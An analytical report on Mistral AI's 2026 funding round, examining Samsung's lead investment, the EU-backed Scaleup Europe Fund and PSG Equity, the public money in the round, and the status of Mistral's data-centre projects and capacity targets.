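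Samsung may also benefit from exclusivity. *Samsung Electronics-Mistral AI Investment Agreement Signed on Occasion of Lee-Macron Summit* (Choi, 2026) reported that Mistral will help develop an in-house model exclusive to Samsung. This may only mean that nobody else can use the model trained on Samsung's data, which is an ordinary precaution. But if it also bars Mistral's engineers from using what they learn at Samsung to help other chip makers, Samsung gets an advantage over its competitors and Mistral gives up potential customers. Neither company has published the exclusivity terms.

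### Samsung as a possible supplier

On 2 April 2026 Mensch visited Samsung's Hwaseong campus, south of Seoul, and met Jun Young-hyun, the head of the chip division. They discussed AI memory and chip supply chains, according to unnamed industry sources cited in The Korea Times article *Samsung, Mistral AI discuss cooperation in AI memory sector*. One of the sources thought Mistral wanted a reliable supply of memory, which was scarce at the time. The cooperation therefore seems to have started at least partly with what Samsung could sell to Mistral, although the September announcement was almost entirely about what Mistral would do for Samsung.

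The most sought-after product is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). AI processors can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply them with numbers. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory chips and connecting them with thousands of tiny vertical wires. The stack sits beside the processor in the same package, so a lot of data can travel the short distance between them at once.

For every word or part of a word that Mistral Large 3 writes, for example, the processors have to read about 41 billion weights, or 41 gigabytes at one byte each. The HBM on an Nvidia H200 can deliver 4.8 terabytes a second, so one chip would need about 8.5 milliseconds to read the weights, but only about 0.04 milliseconds to do the arithmetic at its top speed. (Spreading the model over several chips shortens both times.) The processor therefore spends most of its time waiting for memory, even with HBM. Operators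 reduce the waiting by answering many users at once, so that each weight is read once for several answers, but then the memory also has to hold every user's conversation.

Samsung, its South Korean rival SK Hynix and the American company Micron make nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Mistral would not normally buy HBM from them, because Nvidia buys it and sells Mistral processors with the memory already attached. Mistral would need its own supply only if it had its own processor made. It could more easily use Samsung's ordinary memory and storage, which go in the rest of a server.

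*삼성, ‘유럽의 오픈AI’에 베팅…미스트랄 4.7조 투자판 주도* (Kwon Seo-ah, 2026) lists HBM, data-centre chips and foundry work among the things Samsung could supply if Mistral expands its data centres. Neither Samsung's September announcement nor Park Ji-eun's article about the third-quarter report mentions a supply contract with Mistral.

That article also shows why a contract is hard to rule out. Samsung has a public $16.5 billion agreement to make chips for Tesla until 2033, but its overseas subsidiaries also have multi-year memory contracts with several customers the article doesn't name. Mistral could in principle be one of them. Its absence from Samsung's five largest customers, which together provide about 24% of revenue, doesn't rule this out, because a company of Mistral's size wouldn't be among them even if it bought all its memory from Samsung.

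### Samsung as a shareholder

The widely repeated figure of €1 billion for Samsung's undisclosed investment comes from the July reports and was probably too high even then. Stanciuc found that the Financial Times had written "hundreds of millions of euros" and that other publications rounded this up. Edaily's *삼성전자, 유럽 최대 AI 스타트업 미스트랄에 1.7조 투자 검토* (2026) attributed 1.7 trillion won, slightly more than €1 billion, to the Financial Times. By September, Kwon was describing the July figure as "up to" €1 billion.

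An investment of €1 billion would have bought about 4.8% of Mistral and made up a third of the round, while €300 million would have bought 1.4%. Both amounts loosely fit "hundreds of millions", and either could be enough to lead a round in which the average investor put in €130 million. The Samsung group may own a little more, because Samsung Venture Investment bought shares in 2024.

Samsung filed the Korean version of its third-quarter report on 16 November, and that report was the first obvious place to look for the real figure. Park Ji-eun's article on it covers sales, profits, factories and customers but not the Mistral stake. First- and third-quarter reports are also less complete than the others. Samsung's *2026 Interim Business Report* (2026) for the first quarter omits the company's history and information on its own stock, among other sections, under the Korean regulator's guidelines.

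Samsung's annual report, due by the end of March 2027, should therefore be a better source. Korean annual reports normally list a company's investments in other companies, with the purchase price, the percentage owned and the value in the accounts. The useful figures are those listed under Mistral's name, because the total Samsung spent on shares during the year would also include other companies. The parent company's list may leave Mistral out if a foreign subsidiary bought the stake.

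Whatever the amount, Samsung can easily afford it. It made an operating profit of 254 trillion won in the first nine months of 2026, so €1 billion is less than two days' profit. Samsung therefore probably didn't invest mainly to make money on the shares, since even doubling its money would barely affect its results. The investment is also weaker evidence of Samsung's confidence than the title of lead investor suggests, because Samsung is risking far less relative to its size than a venture fund that put a tenth of its money into Mistral.

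### The signing at the Élysée

The French and South Korean governments were close to the deal from the start. Mensch visited Hwaseong while President Emmanuel Macron of France was in South Korea on a state visit, and the next day Mensch met Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, at the state lunch. On 8 September, President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea was in Paris, and the companies signed their investment agreement in front of him and Macron after the presidents' summit.

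South Korea's presidential office expects the agreement to speed up technological cooperation between the two countries, Choi reported. This political hope doesn't mean that either government guaranteed Samsung's investment or helped set the price. The summit probably influenced the date, so the date doesn't show when the two companies settled their terms.

The signing ceremony could also make the factory project seem more definite than it is. Samsung and Mistral signed at a ceremony for memorandums of understanding, which typically record the parties' intentions and are often not binding. The investment is firmer, since Mistral had already announced the round that morning. The companies have not disclosed how much of Mistral's software Samsung has to buy, or for how long.

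### OpenAI, Anthropic and the ASML parallel

Samsung has made agreements with several AI companies, including Mistral. In October 2025 it became a memory partner for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and in May 2026 it invested in Anthropic's Series H round, as Park Ji-eun recounts. The OpenAI agreement was mainly about selling chips, while the Anthropic investment gave Samsung shares and raised hopes of more orders.

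Those hopes were partly about Samsung's foundry, which had 7.2% of the world market in 2025, compared with about 70% for Taiwan's TSMC, according to The Star's *Samsung, SK Hynix acquire stakes in Anthropic* (2026). The Exchange Asia's *Samsung, SK Hynix Invest In Anthropic* points out that Samsung is the only one of Anthropic's memory partners that could also manufacture processors for it. The foundry has been losing money, so a well-known customer would be worth more to it than to the memory business, which can already sell everything it makes.

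Samsung SDS, the group's listed IT services company, has its own Anthropic stake of about 89 billion won, or €57 million, which followed a partnership agreement in July (Seo Young-wook, 2026, *삼성SDS, 앤스로픽 주주 됐다…890억 지분 확보*). That figure doesn't indicate how much Samsung Electronics put into Anthropic or Mistral, but readers of a headline about "Samsung's stake" could easily confuse the two companies' investments.

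Samsung therefore has links to at least three of the companies that might need its chips, and hasn't picked Mistral over its American competitors. That is sensible for a supplier that can't know which of them will grow fastest. Mistral differs in that Samsung led its round and plans to let Mistral's models work with the chip division's most sensitive data. In the Anthropic round, Samsung was only one of many participants, and the co-leads were the investment firms Capital Group and Coatue and Singapore's sovereign fund GIC.

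ASML's investment in 2025 is a closer match. Both investors led a round and combined buying shares with an agreement to use Mistral's models. Jang Yu-mi (2026), in *ASML 이어 삼성도 베팅…'프랑스 AI' 미스트랄, 반도체 핵심 파트너로 급부상*, sees the two deals as a progression that could take Mistral's technology from chip-making equipment to the factories that use it.

But ASML is easier to judge. It published the price and size of its stake, and it sells machines to chip makers, not to AI companies, so it had little prospect of getting its €1.3 billion back as orders from Mistral. It also bought more shares in September, after working with the company for a year, which is a modest sign that it was satisfied, though it may just have wanted to limit its dilution.

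### Endorsement or supplier financing

On a favourable reading, Samsung's investment means that an expert buyer has examined Mistral's product and found it good. Chip manufacturing is a hard test for any software, and Samsung's engineers can tell a useful tool from a good demonstration. Park Ji-eun reported that the Financial Times took the investment as an example of how Mistral's technology could be used in advanced manufacturing.

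The timing weakens this reading, because Samsung announced the partnership and the investment together and said it was about to start the factory work. It may have run trials beforehand, but it hasn't published any results. The investment is therefore evidence of what Samsung expects Mistral's models to do in its factories, rather than of what they have already done there.

On an unfavourable reading, Samsung is financing its own customer. Suppose it invests €1 billion in Mistral, which then spends €1 billion on Samsung's chips. Samsung has its cash back and reports €1 billion of extra sales, and an important industrial company appears to have confirmed Mistral's valuation. But nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. Around 2000, the telecoms equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent their customers billions to buy equipment. When many of those customers went bankrupt, the manufacturers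 lost both the loans and future sales.

Samsung has little reason at the moment to pay customers to buy its memory, because it can't make enough to meet demand. The average price of its memory in the first nine months of 2026 was about 270% above the 2025 average, and the company expected demand for server chips to keep the market undersupplied, Fortune (2026) reported in July. Even if Mistral spent the entire €3 billion on Samsung memory, which is out of the question, the purchase would equal only 1.4% of Samsung's memory revenue for those nine months.

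Because of the shortage, the supply relationship could matter more to Mistral than to Samsung. If having Samsung as a shareholder gave Mistral priority for memory, Mistral might have accepted a lower share price or given Samsung better terms in return. The worry about supplier financing applies more directly to Nvidia, which also invested in the round and makes the processors that Mistral trains its models on. It could apply to Samsung later, if the shortage ends and Samsung needs orders to fill its factories, or sooner, if its foundry starts looking for AI companies that want their own processors.

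On the public evidence, Samsung most likely made an investment that was small by its own standards in a supplier it wants to try out. Mistral might also buy Samsung's chips one day. The investment supports Mistral's claim that industrial companies want models they can run themselves. It is much weaker evidence for the €21 billion valuation, because Samsung could gain from the partnership even if it overpaid for the shares.

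Results from Samsung's factories would strengthen the favourable reading. The best evidence would be a comparison of yields, or of the time engineers need to find a fault, between production lines that use Mistral's models and similar lines that don't. Samsung may never publish that, because it keeps its yields secret. Almost as good would be a paid contract that Samsung renews after the first trials or extends to more factories, or orders from chip makers that own no Mistral shares.

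Supplier financing would produce different evidence, such as a promise by Mistral to buy Samsung's chips, investment instalments that depend on orders, or purchases at above-market prices. An ordinary supply contract at market prices wouldn't prove it, because Mistral needs memory from some supplier anyway.

Samsung's accounts may not reveal any of this. They report transactions with affiliates, but a company usually counts as an affiliate only if the investor owns around 20% of it or has significant influence in some other way. Samsung could therefore include sales to a company in which it owns less than 5% in its total revenue without listing them separately. Mistral's own accounts are more likely to help, particularly if it lists on a stock exchange and has to describe its important contracts with shareholders. Until then, a journalist or customer can ask Mistral how much of its revenue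 comes from companies that own its shares, and how much it spends with them.

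## The Scaleup Europe Fund, PSG and the public money in the round

PSG Equity, one of the round's two co-leads, invests to make money for its clients. The other, the Scaleup Europe Fund, is also supposed to make money, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, set it up so that promising technology companies could grow without depending on investors from outside Europe. Unlike Samsung, neither co-lead makes chips or has factories in which to try out Mistral's models.

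### Where the fund's money comes from

European start-ups can often raise their first few million euros at home, but raising several hundred million there is much harder. According to the European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund*, no fund of comparable size was buying shares directly in Europe's strategic technology companies at this later stage. The council, which runs the EU's programme for backing new technologies, could invest at most €30 million per company under its existing scheme. Lepke and colleagues cite European Investment Bank data showing that 82% of scale-up deals in the EU from 2013 to 2023 had a foreign lead investor. Mistral's September round would also count as such a deal, because Samsung led it and PSG is American.

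Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the fund in September 2025. Its target was later set at about €5 billion. The Commission has committed €1 billion from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme (European Commission, *Scaleup Europe Fund to start making investments*, 2026). Denmark's state-owned export and investment fund, EIFO, has committed €200 million (Didymus, *EIFO anchors EQT-managed European scaleup fund with €200m commitment*, 2026).

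The Commission names the other founding investors but doesn't say how much each is investing. They are Novo Holdings of Denmark, CriteriaCaixa and Santander of Spain, a group of Italian foundations with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, the Dutch pension fund ABP, Wallenberg Investments of Sweden and the German insurer Allianz. ActuIA's *EQT appointed manager of the €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund* points out that none of them is French. One of the fund's first large investments nevertheless went to a French company.

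The fund may not have €5 billion yet. It started work on 4 August 2026 while still raising money, and EQT (2026) said in May that the final size could be higher or lower than the target. EQT has promised a "significant commitment" of its own money but hasn't given a figure.

### Why a private firm runs it

The Commission held an open competition for a private manager to run the Scaleup Europe Fund, rather than having officials choose the companies. The competition closed in February 2026, and the board of the European Innovation Council's investment fund confirmed EQT as the winner on 18 May. European Business Magazine's *EQT's New Mission* argues that if officials had chosen the companies, critics would have predicted slow decisions, political favourites and poor returns.

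The council's stated reasons were EQT's record in growth and technology investing, its European roots, its capacity to run a fund of this size and its ability to raise more private money. The last was essential because the fund still needed billions from other investors. EQT was managing €269 billion at the end of March, so it already had many large clients to ask.

EQT's investment committee, chaired by former EQT chief executive Christian Sinding, decides which companies the fund backs. The Commission has a say in how the fund is governed, on the same terms as the other investors, but it doesn't approve individual deals, so it didn't have to decide whether Mistral was worth €21 billion. Vestbee, a website for start-ups and investors, likens the arrangement to a private growth fund rather than an EU grant programme.

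EQT may have other business interests in Mistral, though. Lepke and colleagues write that Mistral will gain access to EQT's large data-centre business and introductions to customers. If Mistral rented space in a data centre that another EQT fund owns, EQT would profit from both the rent and any rise in Mistral's shares. There is no public evidence of such a contract, but an official responsible for the EU's €1 billion could reasonably ask how EQT would handle one.

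### Eligibility and the size of investments

The main eligibility rule is that a company must be in an EU country or another country that takes part in the relevant section of Horizon Europe, or must intend to move to one. It must also be developing a strategic technology, such as AI, semiconductors or biotechnology, and be at Series B or later. Mistral, a Paris AI company raising a Series D, easily qualifies. The published rules don't exclude companies with large foreign shareholders. If they did, Mistral would be ineligible.

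Published figures for the fund's planned investment size differ. The European Innovation Council gives €100 million and above, including later investments in the same company. EQT's *Scaleup Europe Fund* lists a range of €30 million to €300 million, and possibly €500 million or more in one company over time. Sinding gave the same €30 million to €300 million range in June, when he told Zamfir (2026), in *Încep finanțările de câte 30-300 milioane EUR pentru companiile tech europene*, that the fund would back 30 to 35 companies.

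These figures are compatible. €5 billion divided among 30 to 35 companies averages about €140 million to €170 million each, before fees. But EQT plans for more than half of the companies to be early investments, which will presumably get less at first. If the fund backed 32 companies and put €50 million into each of 18 young ones, it would have €4.1 billion left for the other 14, or about €290 million each. An established company like Mistral could therefore receive close to €300 million within EQT's plan.

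### The ICEYE deal

Reports of €450 million and €1 billion for the fund's first investment, in the Finnish satellite company ICEYE, do not necessarily mean that the fund broke its €300 million limit. Tech.eu's *Scaleup Europe Fund makes first investment, co-leading Iceye's €1BN round* (2026) gives the size of the whole round, which is easy to mistake for the fund's own contribution.

ICEYE raised €450 million by selling new shares, and sales by existing shareholders brought the total above €1 billion. Both figures cover all the investors. The buyers included the American firm General Atlantic, the Qatar Investment Authority, Nokia and several Finnish institutions, according to Chomsky's *ICEYE raises over €1 billion in Series F funding*. Paperjam's *The European Scale-up Fund selects Iceye as its first investment* states that the fund's share is undisclosed. The deal therefore provides no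 evidence that the fund exceeded its limit, and no figure for estimating its investment in Mistral.

The timing of the ICEYE deal also shows that an investor can be called a co-lead even when it's unclear whether it helped set the price. ICEYE announced the round, at a valuation of more than €10 billion, on 9 June. The fund didn't legally exist until 4 August, and EQT (2026) announced the next day that the fund had co-led the round. EQT may have been negotiating since the spring, but ICEYE named only General Atlantic as a lead when it published the valuation. Being a co-lead of Mistral's round doesn't prove that the fund helped set the price there either.

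### How much the fund put into Mistral

EQT hasn't disclosed this figure either. Lepke and colleagues call Mistral the fund's third investment and give the size of the whole round, but not how much the fund invested. The published limits still allow a useful estimate.

| Invested by the fund | Share of a €5 billion fund | Share of the round | Stake in Mistral | EU budget money included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
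| €30 million | 0.6% | 1% | 0.14% | €6 million |
| €100 million | 2% | 3.3% | 0.5% | €20 million |
| €300 million | 6% | 10% | 1.4% | €60 million |
| €500 million | 10% | 17% | 2.4% | €100 million |

The top row is unlikely, because €30 million would be oddly small for the co-lead of a €3 billion round. The bottom row is possible, but the fund would then be making in one purchase an investment that EQT describes as built up over time. A reasonable working range is €100 million to €300 million.

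The last column assumes that the fund reaches its target, so that the Commission's €1 billion is a fifth of the total. If it stopped at €3 billion, the Commission's part would be a third, and €300 million invested in Mistral would include €100 million from the EU budget. (Investors who join a fund late normally pay for their part of the earlier deals, so the final size matters more than how much the fund had on 8 September.)

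Landauro and Howcroft called the fund "EU-backed", which is better than "EU-funded" because most of the fund's target is supposed to come from other investors. "EU-funded" also suggests a grant, which a company gets without having to repay it or give up shares, whereas the fund bought part of Mistral and can lose its money. TNW called it "the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund", which is correct about who started it but could make readers think the Commission chose Mistral.

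### Luxembourg, Bpifrance and other public money

Luxembourg is the only public investor in the round whose contribution is known. Its finance ministry announced an investment of €10 million, according to Tageblatt's *Luxemburg investiert 10 Millionen Euro in Mistral AI* (2026). That is about 0.33% of the round and buys about 0.05% of the company. Luxembourg is also spending €40 million on its partnership with Mistral. Tageblatt describes this as state investment too, but most of it pays for licences and support, so it should not be counted as part of Luxembourg's stake.

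As a customer, Luxembourg has four times as much money at stake as it does as a shareholder, so its investment, like Samsung's, is weak evidence about the price. The shareholding also gives the government a small financial reason to renew its contract with Mistral, although a gain or loss on €10 million of shares shouldn't decide which software a country's civil servants use.

Bpifrance, which belongs to the French state and the state-owned Caisse des Dépôts, hasn't disclosed how much it invested in the round. It was also one of seven banks that lent Mistral $830 million in March 2026, according to BeBeez. That loan is less risky than Mistral's shares because lenders are repaid before shareholders.

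Belfius is easy to miss in a count of public investors because it looks like an ordinary commercial bank, but the Belgian state has owned all or most of it since 2011. Some public money may also have reached Mistral through venture funds. The European Investment Fund, an EU body that invests in such funds, presents Mistral as a case study and describes the venture firm Headline as one of Mistral's first investors. Headline bought shares again in September, though not necessarily through a fund with EU money.

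ABP manages the pensions of Dutch government and education workers. The money it puts into the Scaleup Europe Fund is their retirement savings, so it isn't public money, despite ABP's connection to the public sector.

If the fund reaches €5 billion and invested €300 million in Mistral, the EU budget's share of that investment is €60 million and Denmark's is €12 million. Adding Luxembourg's €10 million gives €82 million, or less than 3% of the round. Bpifrance and Belfius could raise the total considerably, so nobody can give a reliable figure for all the public money. But the EU budget's share of the round is small on any plausible assumption.

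### Conditions attached to the public money

The public statements about the round and the fund contain none of the conditions one might expect public investors to set, such as a promise to stay in Europe, a limit on foreign ownership or extra safety tests.

The European Innovation Council says the fund should reduce the risk of companies moving abroad or coming under foreign control, but the location rule only determines which companies can receive money. Nothing published requires a company to return the money or accept a penalty if it later leaves. The rule also doesn't tie a company to any one country. Paperjam notes that ICEYE left Luxembourg in 2024, and the company still qualified in Finland.

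With 1.4% of the votes, the fund couldn't stop Mistral from moving its headquarters or selling itself to an American company if the other shareholders agreed. It would need a special right, such as a veto. EQT also has to follow investment guidelines agreed with the fund's investors, which could contain further restrictions. An official who wants to know whether public money protects European control of Mistral should ask EQT whether the fund has a veto and what happens if Mistral relocates.

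Mistral has to follow the EU's AI Act whoever owns its shares. The fund could have asked for further safety measures, such as independent testing before Mistral releases its most capable models, but neither EQT nor Mistral has said whether it did.

### PSG Equity

PSG is a growth equity firm based in Boston. Growth equity investors typically back companies that already have paying customers and need money to expand. Venture capital, by contrast, backs young companies that may have no sales, while buyout investors take over mature companies, often with borrowed money. PSG has specialised in software businesses since 2014, many of them far smaller than Mistral. It often takes a large or controlling stake and helps the company buy smaller competitors. A small stake in a €21 billion company that needs large numbers of chips is therefore unusual for PSG.

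TNW dates PSG's first investment to the Series C of September 2025, but the Caisse des Dépôts announcement doesn't list PSG among the participants. PSG may have joined after the announcement or bought its shares from an existing shareholder. If it bought new shares in that round, it spent at most about €400 million, because ASML provided €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion raised. Its stake would then have been at most 3.4%, and probably much less, since at least seven other investors shared that €400 million.

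PSG's decision to invest again is useful evidence because, as a shareholder, it had probably seen more of Mistral's accounts than an outsider, and it has no known plans to sell chips to Mistral or use its models in a factory. But PSG also gained from a higher price. Shares bought for €100 million at the 2025 price would be worth about €154 million at the new one, and PSG could report such a gain to its own investors.

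PSG will eventually have to sell its stake, because funds like PSG's usually last about ten years and aim to sell each investment well before the end. If PSG wanted to triple its money in five years, a return of about 25% a year, Mistral would have to be worth €63 billion by then, or €79 billion if later rounds had diluted PSG's stake by a fifth. PSG would do equally well whether Mistral reached that value by listing on the Paris stock market or by being sold to an American company.

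A public investor might accept a lower return, or wait longer for a sale, to keep research jobs, tax revenue and control of an important technology in Europe. Luxembourg and Bpifrance can do this if they choose. The Scaleup Europe Fund has less freedom, because EQT promises to take investment decisions "on commercial grounds alone". If an American company offered €79 billion for Mistral and the best European alternative was a listing at €60 billion, the American offer would be better commercially, but the listing would better serve the fund's purpose. The published documents don't explain how EQT would choose.

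### Whether governments should buy shares in Mistral

The case for public co-investment is that a European company should be able to raise very large sums without most of the money, and eventually most of the ownership, coming from outside Europe. Buying shares also gives taxpayers part of any profit, which a grant doesn't. And a well-known public investor may encourage others to join; EQT claims that every euro the fund invests "helps mobilise more".

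That last argument is weak for Mistral. Samsung, Nvidia, BlackRock and several leading American venture firms all invested in September, and they hardly needed encouragement from Brussels. If the round had more willing buyers than shares, the fund's €100 million or €300 million replaced money that other investors would have put in. The same doubt applies to ICEYE, which had announced its round two months before the fund said it had joined. A defender could fairly reply that the point was to change who owned the shares rather than how much Mistral raised, but a stake of around 1% doesn't change the ownership very much.

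The fund also invested late and at a high price. A hundred million euros invested in Mistral in September 2025 would now be a stake of about 0.73%, while the same sum a year later bought 0.48%. ICEYE's valuation had just quadrupled, according to Bloomberg Government's *Satellite Startup Iceye Valuation Tops €10 Billion on New Funds* (2026). The fund did not yet exist when these companies were cheaper, and their valuations could still rise. EQT also has a reason to mix established companies with young ones, since it expects the established ones to produce returns sooner. But a new fund under political pressure to show results may be tempted to start with famous companies, and both ICEYE and Mistral were already famous.

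Concentration is a smaller worry. If the fund put in €300 million and Mistral failed completely, the fund would lose 6% of its money, and its other investments would have to earn about 6.4% more in total to make up the loss. Funds of this kind expect several failures and rely on a few large successes. The risk would be greater if EQT kept adding to the fund's stake, because a €500 million stake would be a tenth of the fund, and other AI investments could fall in value at the same time.

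On 9 November the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, announced another initiative for tech scale-ups, worth more than €10 billion. Seven countries are committing around €2 billion to a "fund of funds", which invests in other funds rather than directly in companies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026). Fourteen institutions have said they intend to invest the other €8 billion or more, so the whole sum is not yet certain to be available. The Commission is also planning a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund. Both programmes are separate from the Scaleup Europe Fund, and neither took part in Mistral's September round.

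These programmes will be easier to justify than the Mistral investment if they back younger companies that can't find other investors. A satellite or biotechnology company that needs €100 million for its first factory, and has no shareholders like Samsung or Nvidia, is a better example of the problem the Commission described.

The oldest objection to such programmes is that governments are bad at picking winners. EQT's independence partly answers this, since no minister can order the fund to rescue a company in a marginal constituency. But the Commission chose which technologies the fund would back and limited it to Europe, which has very few companies that train large general-purpose language models. Once the Commission had included AI, Mistral was an obvious candidate whoever managed the fund.

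The Commission also enforces the AI Act against companies like Mistral, in which it now has an indirect financial interest worth perhaps €20 million to €60 million. That is tiny compared with the EU budget, and EQT's independence gives the Commission some distance from the shares. The Commission's political interest is harder to separate from its role as regulator, because a heavy fine or a delayed model would hurt a company that its own fund has presented as a European champion. Publishing the size of the stake and any special rights attached to it would at least let competitors and the public judge whether Mistral gets gentler treatment.

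## The data centres and capacity contracts

Mistral plans to spend part of the €3 billion on computing capacity, but it seems to have announced all of its known data-centre projects before the round. To judge their progress, a reader has to collect the same facts about each site: who owns the building and the chips, how much power there is, who is paying, when the site is due to open and whether it has opened. Companies rarely publish all of this in one place, and some of the figures for Mistral's main site are inconsistent.

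### Announced, contracted, connected and in use

Companies give the size of a data centre in megawatts because the power supply limits how many chips the site can run. An announced megawatt is only planned. It is contracted once a grid operator or landlord has promised to supply it by a certain date, connected once the line works, and in use once chips are running on it.

The largest project with Mistral's name on it is Campus IA, a complex planned at Fouju, south-east of Paris. Mistral's partners there are Bpifrance, Nvidia and MGX, an investment company from the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia gives the planned size as 1,400 megawatts. In January, the French grid operator RTE signed a contract to provide 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and a second stage of 700 megawatts before the end of 2029 (RTE, 2026). That power can't run AI models until the campus has buildings filled with chips. The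 partners also haven't disclosed how much of the campus Mistral may use, so the 240 megawatts shouldn't be counted as Mistral's.

The grid contract is still valuable. Loupia (2026) reported for the French technology site Clubic that data centres in the most crowded parts of the Paris region wait up to nine years for a connection, longer than it takes to get permits and build. Phantom projects add to the delay because they can hold places in the queue. RTE's contract with Campus IA is an accelerated one.

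The 44 megawatts that Mistral gives for its main site covers only the computing equipment (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). Some megawatt figures for other sites also include cooling and everything else in the building. If cooling and other losses add 20%, Mistral's site needs about 53 megawatts from the grid.

### The sites

| Site | Owner of the building | Chips | Power | Financing | Due | Latest public status |
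|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, GB200 cluster | Eclairion | 18,000 Nvidia GB200 | 40 MW announced | Not disclosed | 2025 | Training models since early 2026 |
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, GB300 cluster | Eclairion | 13,800 Nvidia GB300 | Brings the total to 44 MW | $830 million bank loan | Second quarter of 2026 | Unfinished in June; opening unconfirmed |
| Les Ulis | Probably Digital Realty | Not disclosed | 10 MW | Not disclosed | Third quarter of 2026 | Opening unconfirmed |
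| Borlänge, Sweden | EcoDataCenter | Nvidia Vera Rubin, number not disclosed | Not disclosed | €1.2 billion, split not disclosed | 2027 | Under construction |
| Fouju (Campus IA) | Joint project of four partners | Not disclosed | 1,400 MW planned for all users | Not disclosed | First grid connection by end of 2027 | Grid contract signed |

Mistral doesn't seem to have announced another site since September. Two weeks before the round, it announced a collaboration with HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company (Mistral AI, *Mistral x HUMAIN*, 2026). The collaboration is meant to support AI in Saudi Arabia and the wider Middle East, so any capacity it produces shouldn't count towards Mistral's European targets.

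### Has the site near Paris opened?

Part of Mistral's planned computing capacity is already in use. In 2025 Eclairion, a French data-centre company, and Fluidstack, a cloud company then based in London, promised Mistral a 40-megawatt cluster of 18,000 chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel by the end of that year, according to insideHPC's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deliver 18K GPU Supercomputer in France* (2025). By September 2025 Mistral was working with Scaleway, a French cloud company, to bring the chips online, BeBeez reported. Lacroix told a conference in May 2026 that the site had been used to train models since early that year (VentureBeat, 2026). The project therefore lost a partner and seems to have slipped by a few months, which is a fairly good record for a company that had previously trained its models on computers rented from Microsoft and Google.

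The 13,800 chips that the banks financed are a later addition. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the seven lenders, expected them to be operational in the second quarter of 2026, while SiliconANGLE reported the second half of the year. In June, Nvidia said the 18,000-chip cluster was operational but that Mistral was still building a 44-megawatt data centre in the same town. As of early December, neither Mistral nor the banks appear to have announced that the newer chips are running. That doesn't prove a delay, because companies tend to publicise a loan or a ground-breaking more than the day the servers start. A customer can check by asking Mistral for a trial on GB300 chips and the date they will be available.

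Mistral's total capacity is probably 44 megawatts, rather than the 84 reached by adding the 40-megawatt cluster to the 44-megawatt data centre. Linklaters wrote that the loan brings Mistral's capacity "to" 44 megawatts, and National Technology News' *Mistral raises $830m to build out Nvidia-powered data centres* also gives 44 as the total. Eclairion's whole site offers up to 60 megawatts, according to DCD, a trade publication on data centres, so 84 wouldn't fit unless Eclairion has expanded it. However, The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* lists the cluster and the data centre as separate facilities, and Nvidia's wording suggests the same.

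The lower total also has a problem, because the chips appear to need more than 44 megawatts. A rack of 72 of these chips draws about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 13,800 new chips would need about 25 megawatts and the 18,000 older ones about 32, for a total of 57. Perhaps Mistral received fewer than 18,000 of the older chips, or doesn't count all of them as its own. Laurent notes that Mistral hasn't said how much of the 44 megawatts the new chips will use. Until it does, 44 megawatts is the best figure for the site because it comes from the lenders' side, and lenders have a strong interest in knowing what they are financing.

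Sources also differ on the number of chips. Linklaters counts 13,800 graphics processors in total. SiliconANGLE describes each GB300 as one central processor combined with two graphics processors, which would give Mistral 27,600. Linklaters' figure is much more likely, since 27,600 graphics processors would need about 50 megawatts, more than the whole site is supposed to have.

A percentage for the growth of Mistral's computing capacity means little unless the measure is stated. Adding the GB300 cluster raises the power figure from 40 to 44 megawatts, or 10%, but raises the number of chips by 77%. Because a GB300 is about 50% faster than a GB200 at the low-precision arithmetic often used for inference, the cluster would raise capacity for that arithmetic by about 115%. An executive could quote any of these percentages, so a journalist who hears that Mistral's own compute will double should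 ask what is doubling and from what date.

### Les Ulis and Borlänge

In May Mistral announced a 10-megawatt site for inference at Les Ulis, also south of Paris. *Mistral AI širi AI infrastrukturu s Digital Realty* (Režić, 2026) reports that in June Digital Realty, an American data-centre company, agreed to host a 10-megawatt Mistral cluster at its Paris South campus. These are probably the same 10 megawatts, since the size, area and timing match. If so, Mistral is moving into an existing campus, which is much quicker than putting up a building. Still, the third quarter has ended without any obvious announcement that the site is open.

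The Swedish project is on a former paper-mill site in Borlänge. EcoDataCenter (2026), the Swedish company that will design, build and operate it, announced with Mistral a "long-term investment of €1.2 billion" and an opening in 2027. According to Data Center Map, construction of the campus began in September 2025, before Mistral signed, and the first phase should be ready in early 2027. This early start makes the 2027 opening more believable. But the first phase is for the campus as a whole, and nobody has confirmed that Mistral's chips will go into it.

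Mistral will lease space in an EcoDataCenter facility, according to BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026), though news reports often give the impression that it is spending €1.2 billion on a data centre of its own. The €1.2 billion could include years of rent as well as chips, and part of it could be EcoDataCenter's money. EcoDataCenter, which belongs to the Swedish fund manager Areim, has arranged €600 million of debt for its own expansion, according to its law firm, White & Case. An investor who subtracts €1.2 billion from Mistral's cash is probably subtracting too much, or at least too early.

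The campus is also much bigger than Mistral's likely share of it. Data Centre Solutions' *EcoDataCenter announces new mega campus* puts the site's total capacity at more than 240 megawatts. Mistral's share might be about 25 megawatts, if €1.2 billion covers everything and Nvidia's chief executive is right that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion.

### The targets for 2027 and 2030

Mistral has 44 megawatts installed or on the way near Paris and 10 at Les Ulis. Another 25 in Borlänge would bring the total to about 80. Its target is 200 megawatts by the end of 2027, so about 120 megawatts have no publicly named site, and Mistral has only a year to find, equip and start that capacity. The gap would be smaller, but still large, if the €1.2 billion in Sweden paid only for chips. Mistral could close it by leasing more capacity in Borlänge or using part of the first grid connection at Fouju.

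It is unclear whether Mistral's target for the end of 2027 refers to capacity in use or under contract. SiliconANGLE wrote that the company hopes to "have" 200 megawatts by then, but Linklaters wrote that its ambition is to "secure" them, which might include signing a lease on an unfinished building. On the public evidence, Mistral could well have 200 megawatts under contract by that date, but it is unlikely to have them all in use.

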